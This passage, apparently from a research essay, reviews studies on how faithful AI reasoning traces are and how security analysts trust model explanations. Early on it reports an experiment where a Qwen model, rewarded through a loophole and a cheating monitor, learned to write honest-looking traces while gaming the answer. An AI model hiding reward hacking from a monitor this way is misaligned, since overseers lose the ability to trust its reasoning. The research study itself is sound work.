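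These results apply only to properties determined by the prompt and the output. That includes whether code cheats on its tests, but usually not whether a verdict is unfinished, because an agent can call the same function vulnerable in two runs after opening its callers in only one. For the theory to apply, the output would have to include a record of the files the agent opened.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole, which gave any negative answer the same reward as a correct one. The model received a further reward if a monitor detected no signs of cheating in its traces. It learned to write traces that looked like honest work and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for traces that were informative about the final answer reduced this behaviour. A security model trained to satisfy a judge of explanations might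 likewise learn what the judge accepts without getting better at analysing code.

### Which sentence mattered

People may also misread traces. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a trace led to a later one. The study used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems. To find the real dependencies, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

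Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause. As a hint, it also showed what the model wrote when that sentence was missing. Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scores did not differ significantly with a background in science or technology, familiarity with reasoning traces, or time spent on a question.

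Agreement between readers also didn't reliably show that they were right. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that some sentences in its traces looked important to readers but had no effect on the sentence in question.

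In one test question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's reasoning started with the question of what to find first. The earlier sentence that repeats the sprint length is a natural choice, but deleting it makes little difference because the number is still in the problem.

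The test therefore measures what makes the model write a particular sentence next, which can differ from what its answer depends on. A reader who chose the sentence with the number misjudged how the text developed but could still have understood the calculation. The low scores are good evidence that people can't reconstruct the writing process from the text, but weaker evidence about whether a security engineer could identify the finding behind a verdict. A closer test would delete a finding such as "no caller rejects zero" and ask readers to predict whether the verdict changes. However, the deletion might itself change how the model works, as Kang and colleagues found.

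In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looked for errors in reasoning traces. Some concentrated on the model's plan, others on key assumptions, and others on repetition as a sign of difficulty. Several found the traces too long and repetitive to follow, and they lost track of which premise supported which conclusion when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To decide whether a step was right, they looked outside the trace, searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

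### Security analysts and trust

Between November 2021 and September 2022, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues recruited 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts and team leaders, for hour-long interviews, reported in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The interviews covered four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar files, and the file's history in earlier attacks. The practitioners found existing explanations helpful for checking whether the model was working properly, but they also wanted context to help them decide what to do, such as how an event related to earlier ones. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

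The practitioners didn't always find traditional rule-based tools easier to understand, especially if the rules were complex or someone else had written them. The rule that triggered an alert is a faithful explanation of that alert, so this suggests a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. But the interviews recorded what people thought of explanations, not whether explanations improved their decisions.

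In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts who took part in an experiment described using explanations in very different ways. One stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and reviewed transactions much faster that way. Another read and double-checked them, but expected to get faster with more trust in the explanations. Presumably much of the time saved would come from checking less, which is only safe if the explanations are reliable.

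Analysts have strong reasons to save time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find one attack, which would take 167 hours at one minute per explanation. Overloaded analysts cope by skimming alerts according to severity and relying too heavily on their tools' scores. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025) concludes that explanations redistribute this mental work without eliminating it.

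Analysts who trust a model more can make worse decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts and 70 are right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 80% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, and so makes 74 good decisions (56 correct acceptances and 18 correct rejections). With explanations, the analyst accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, and makes only 72 good decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) argues that designers should aim for appropriate trust, and reports that the style of an explanation measurably affected how well people's trust was calibrated, how accurate their decisions were and how hard they had to work.

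Claims that explanations help analysts often rest on little evidence. The full title of *PROVEX* includes the phrase "Enhancing SOC Analyst Trust" (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts), but Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that they carried out no formal user study. Their evidence that the explanations help analysts consists of their own assessment and feedback from peers. They do have reasonable evidence that their scores reflect the detector's behaviour on the attack they studied. When they removed the event in which the web server started a shell, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared.

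Dhanuka and Rastogi also describe a false alarm in which the detector reacted to rare but harmless maintenance activity. The explanation accurately highlighted that activity as the trigger. They suggest that this could help an analyst recognise the mistake, but it could just as easily make the alarm more convincing. Only a test with analysts could show which happens more often.

Such tests are uncommon. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues) reviewed the use of explanations in security and found user studies in only 14% of cases, although 58% of the work was meant to help the people who use the models. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), which Dhanuka co-wrote, set out to measure how explanations affect security and mental workload in security operations centres.

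### The use of an unfaithful explanation

Researchers also tend to take reasoning traces at face value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, surveyed papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning. Li and colleagues cite its finding that about 25% of these papers treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. The share was higher in high-stakes fields such as medicine and autonomous systems. Li and colleagues point out that a coherent trace shows only that some reasoning is visible, not that it is faithful.

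Li and colleagues still think traces can be useful. As with the audited reports, an unfaithful explanation can help a developer who can check its claims against the code.

How much this helps depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a full analysis takes time $C$, checking the claims in an explanation takes time $c$, and those claims settle the case with probability $p$. If they don't, the analyst has to do the full analysis anyway. Starting with the explanation saves time on average when

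$$c + (1-p)\,C < C, \quad\text{or}\quad c < pC$$

If the full analysis takes an hour and the explanation settles the case 30% of the time, checking the explanation saves time on average only if it takes less than 18 minutes. An explanation that names one caller and the line where it passes the value could easily be checked in that time. The explanation "No caller rejects zero" might not be, because the developer would have to read every caller, which is most of the full analysis.

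The calculation assumes that the analyst can tell when the claims don't settle the case. The functions cited in the `strlen` argument are in the program and the overflow is plausible, so a hurried reader might confirm that the calls exist and accept the rest.
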